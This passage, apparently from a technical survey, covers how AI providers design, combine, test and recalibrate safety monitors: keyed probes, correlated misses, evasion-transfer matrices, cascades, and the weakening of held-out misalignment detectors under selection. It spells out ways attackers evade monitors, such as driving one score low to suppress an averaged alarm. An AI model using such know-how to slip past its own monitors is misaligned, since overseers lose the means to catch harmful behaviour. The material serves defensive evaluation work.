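A key makes outside audit easier. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of open design, quoted on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), is to separate a protection mechanism from its keys so that many people can review the mechanism without weakening it. A provider could fine-tune a second copy of its model with a throwaway key and let auditors query that copy's monitor as much as they liked. Any evasions they found would transfer only partly to the deployed monitor. A retrained copy of an ordinary probe would be so similar to the original that the provider would have to trust the auditors completely.

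The auditors would need copies with several keys, since evasion between pairs of keys varied from 24% to 59%. They would also need a way to confirm that the deployed system matched the copies they tested. Some flaws would affect every key, so the provider would want time to fix those before anyone published them. Hall and colleagues describe such staged disclosure as normal practice in computer security.

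#### Notice and appeal

Telling users that a monitor exists does a provider little harm if serious attackers already assume there is one. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic tells customers that automated safeguards may block their requests and describes the two categories of activity they block. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also lists in detail what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't stop, names offline monitoring as an additional layer, and invites researchers to report ways around the safeguards. Customers can learn the rules from this without learning how a particular conversation scored.

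Appeals are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Telling users that the monitor flagged a particular conversation would help both an honest security researcher and an attacker. A provider can reduce the problem by having a person reread the conversation and by telling the user the outcome without the score. It can also check who people are in advance. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for verification, which gives them access to its models with fewer interruptions and has had three tiers since October 2026. Verification helps people who know that the safeguards are interrupting their work, but not someone whom a silent monitor has wrongly flagged, since they have no reason to apply.

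## Combining monitors and testing for shared failures

A provider can run a second monitor as well as keeping the first one secret. The second monitor helps only if it catches harmful cases that the first one misses, so it adds no protection when both miss the same cases.

### How overlap limits the benefit

Suppose the provider runs two monitors and acts on an alarm from either. A harmful response then gets through only if both miss it. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of harmful responses that the two monitors miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

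$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each monitor misses 10%, this simplifies to $0.01+0.09\rho$.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Share of one monitor's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss more than five times as many harmful responses as they would if their misses were independent. The second monitor is still worth having, since it cuts the misses from 10% to 5.5%.

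The correlation between two monitors' misses can also look low when one monitor misses everything the other does. If one misses 10% of harmful responses and the other misses 40%, including that same 10%, the correlation is only about 0.41, yet the weaker monitor catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Reporting the share that both miss is therefore safer than reporting the correlation alone.

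A fair test gives a pair of monitors and a single monitor the same total false-positive rate. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless traffic will together flag between 1% and 2% of it, but a single monitor would also catch more if the provider allowed it a false-positive rate of 2%.

Monitors built in very different ways can have correlated misses, because some harmful requests are hard for any monitor to recognise. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard, and each of two monitors independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each monitor misses 10% overall, but 5% get past both, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

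Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar effect with seven safeguards, including two linear probes and a guard model, around a small open model. They attacked each safeguard separately using the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded. They also ran the attack three times with no safeguard. These runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Among pairs that didn't include the guard model, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association. A defender who measured a correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards might attribute it to their similar designs, but the attack alone would produce about the same correlation.

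Choosing the least correlated monitors isn't a reliable way to avoid shared failures. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that correlation barely predicted how much a pair of language-model monitors outperformed the better monitor in the pair, partly because weak monitors that make different mistakes look diverse.

### A probe with a text classifier

Some of the best evidence for mixing types of monitor comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. They paired a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and separately with another text classifier about a third of its size. Each pair's score was a weighted average of its members' scores before the sigmoid. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the pair with the probe let through the fewest attacks and did much better than either monitor alone. The two text classifiers together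 did only modestly better than either alone, even though they took more compute to run.

The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's scores did. All three monitors were trained on similar data, so the probe probably complements the larger classifier better because it reads the model's activations instead of the text.

The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks on which they measured success, which inflates the pairs' results. This probably doesn't explain much of the mixed pair's advantage, because equal weights worked nearly as well for that pair. More seriously, they compared scores on all the jailbreak attempts, not just the ones that were missed. Two monitors could rank most attacks differently and still give their lowest scores to the same few. The attacks also weren't aimed at the probe, so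 the result is weak evidence about whether evading the probe would help someone evade the text classifier.

Averaging may let an attacker who can push one monitor's score very low suppress the other monitor's alarm too. For example, with equal weights and a threshold of 0, raw scores of −5 and 4 average −0.5, so the pair raises no alarm, although the second monitor would have raised one by itself. Acting on either monitor's alarm prevents this but produces more false alarms.

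Google's cascade saves money by consulting a language model only when the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues reported a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most, of 2.64% for their selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash only the 8% or so of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. (Eight per cent of the calls would normally mean about a twelfth of the cost, so the two figures may come from different settings, or the uncertain prompts may have been unusually short.)

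Sending Flash more prompts than the best setting did increased the error. The probe must therefore have been right about some prompts that Flash got wrong, which is what a defender wants from a pair of monitors. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers found the best setting using the test data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though the cost saving is much clearer.

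A cascade gives uneven protection against evasion. An attack that lowers the probe's score slightly may leave it in the uncertain range, so the input goes to the language model. But if the attack pushes the score below that range, the input passes without review by the language model.

### How to measure transfer

Low correlation on ordinary attacks doesn't guarantee low transfer. In its training experiment, Aether measured whether working against one monitor weakens another. Its report, *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, distinguishes this from whether one monitor catches what another misses.

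To measure transfer, a defender can prepare attacks against each monitor in turn and score all of them with every monitor. The results form a matrix. Here is an invented example with two probes and a text classifier, all set to flag 1% of harmless responses:

| Monitor used to prepare the attacks | Harmful responses | Missed by probe A | Missed by probe B | Missed by text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
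| None | 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Probe A | 150 | 60% | 46% | 14% |
| Probe B | 150 | 48% | 62% | 12% |
| Text classifier | 150 | 12% | 14% | 50% |

Let $E_{ij}$ be the share of harmful responses that monitor $j$ misses when the attacker worked against monitor $i$, and let $E_{0j}$ be the share it misses when the attacker used no monitor. The increase due to transfer is

$$T_{ij}=E_{ij}-E_{0j}$$

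Each of the three monitors misses 10% of ordinary attacks. When attackers try to evade probe A, probe B's miss rate rises by 36 percentage points and the text classifier's by 4. The text classifier therefore looks like a much better partner for probe A.

The attacks in the top row should have had the same effort and number of attempts as the others. In a training experiment, their equivalent is a run with no monitor penalty.

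Leaving out this control can produce badly misleading results. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts past every safeguard and found that one probe and a text filter let through exactly the same harmful responses. The two matched because neither blocked any prompts, so both returned whatever the unprotected model wrote. Without the unprotected model's scores on the same prompts, this could have looked like perfect transfer.

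#### Thresholds and harmful responses

The tester should fix every threshold on separate harmless data before seeing the attacks. Otherwise, they could choose thresholds that make a favoured monitor look good. If the test involves training the model, they can also report recall after recalibrating the thresholds, to show whether a drop in recall comes from a degraded monitor or an outdated threshold.

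Only responses that are still harmful should count as evasions. Suppose an attacker made 300 attempts to evade probe A, and half produced refusals or useless answers. Probe B should raise no alarm on those 150. If it missed 46% of the other 150, a tester who counted the harmless responses as evasions would report a miss rate of 73%.

This makes the test depend on the grader that judges harm. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same language-model grader the same response twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader labeled 167 of those harmful. Counting these refusals as harmless would have hidden many successful attacks. The researchers reduced the noise by taking the majority of five judgments and giving identical responses the same verdict.

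#### Small samples

In the invented matrix, the text classifier's miss rate rose from 10% of 200 cases to 14% of 150. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about −3 to 11 percentage points, so working against probe A might not have affected the text classifier's miss rate at all.

Very small samples need a confidence interval that still has some width when the observed rate is zero. If a monitor misses none of 20 evasions, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Alotaibi and Ahmed use for many of their rates, has an upper limit of about 16%.

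These intervals treat the attacks as a random sample, but one run of an automated attack can differ a lot from the next. On a second model, Alotaibi and Ahmed first estimated a correlation of 0.504 between two unprotected runs. After a third run, the average correlation across the three pairs of runs was 0.304. A tester should repeat the whole search several times and report how much the results vary.

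#### Testing the whole system

A matrix of single monitors doesn't cover attacks on all of them together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a combination of six safeguards, 57% of attempts succeeded, compared with 47% that succeeded against all six separately. The combination also refused 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 56% that were refused by at least one safeguard on its own.

Two of the six safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, so they could interfere with the others. Monitors that only read activations would interact less. But an attacker could still look for responses that evade every monitor at once, so the matrix needs another row for attacks against the complete system.

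### Keeping the results up to date

Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default whenever the model's weights change. In the least demanding check, the provider runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and uses the average and spread of their scores to estimate how many harmless prompts will now exceed the old threshold.

Shire and Kim tested this check on updates to several open models. Across the layers they examined, it detected 92% of cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the bad cases.

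The stored prompts must not include harmful ones. With 1,000 prompts and a target of flagging 1% of them, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts in the collection could have the ten highest scores and push the threshold far too high. When harmful prompts made up 1% of the collection, the recalibrated monitors flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Recalibrating on harmless prompts also can't show whether recall has fallen. In one test, Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and weakened detection of one category of harm without triggering either check. A set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the problem. A provider who keeps such a set for each category can also use it to see whether the monitors have started to miss the same cases.

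#### Numerical differences between servers

A monitor's verdict can change even when the model's weights don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each result rounds down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes together.

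Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested probes on three open models while varying the numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed for probes that read the twentieth generated token.

Most of that increase came from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model produces, and the rest of the response then differs too. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with 0.15% when the tokens matched at every point Khatri checked.

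These changes went in both directions, so most of them canceled out in average accuracy. At the twentieth token, average accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points, and AUROC never moved by more than 0.05. A provider measuring the effect on its own servers should therefore compare individual verdicts.

The probes in this study detected spam and judged whether film reviews were positive, and the servers processed at most 16 requests at a time. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive, because their tasks are harder and their false-positive rates are low. However, changing the hardware alone may have little effect. When Shire and Kim moved one model between two types of graphics processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

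For a transfer test, the remedy is to save each response and have every monitor score the same text. If the tester generates fresh responses for each monitor, some of the disagreement between monitors will come from differences in the responses. Running one monitor on two fresh sets of responses would show how much disagreement this causes.

### How often to consult a held-out monitor

Checking a held-out monitor often during training reveals problems sooner, but repeatedly choosing models by its scores makes it less held out. Selecting models this way still weakens the monitor much less than training on its scores. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a developer whose methods produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended, 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so out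 of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, misaligned models may learn to pass too, leaving the chance near 10%.

Adding a second test of the same quality raises the 50% to 90% if the two tests make independent mistakes. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to about 63%, and if they make identical mistakes, it stays at 50%.

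The argument assumes that each new model is a fresh random draw. Real developers usually adjust whatever scored best last time, which is closer to training on the score. The post accepts that adjusting models this way can overfit to the test, but argues that in ordinary machine learning this causes far fewer problems than training does. The test also helps less if aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

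Choosing the best-scoring of many model versions can produce an apparent improvement by chance. Suppose twenty versions misbehave equally often, and their average scores on a held-out monitor vary randomly around 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest score will typically be about 41, so a developer who picks that version will seem to have improved the model by 9 points, although it behaves no better than the others. With two versions, the apparent improvement would be about 3 points. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that relying on the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them.

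Developers can reduce the conflict by using one held-out monitor often and saving another for major decisions, such as whether to release the model. If the first monitor's scores improve and the second's don't, repeated selection may have favoured models that the first monitor scores incorrectly. The saved monitor has to fail in different ways from the first, so a retrained copy would be a poor choice. A keyed monitor with a new key would be better, though evasions still carry over between some pairs of keys. Developers can also write down in advance which results would stop a training run, so they aren't tempted to keep adjusting the model until the score looks acceptable.
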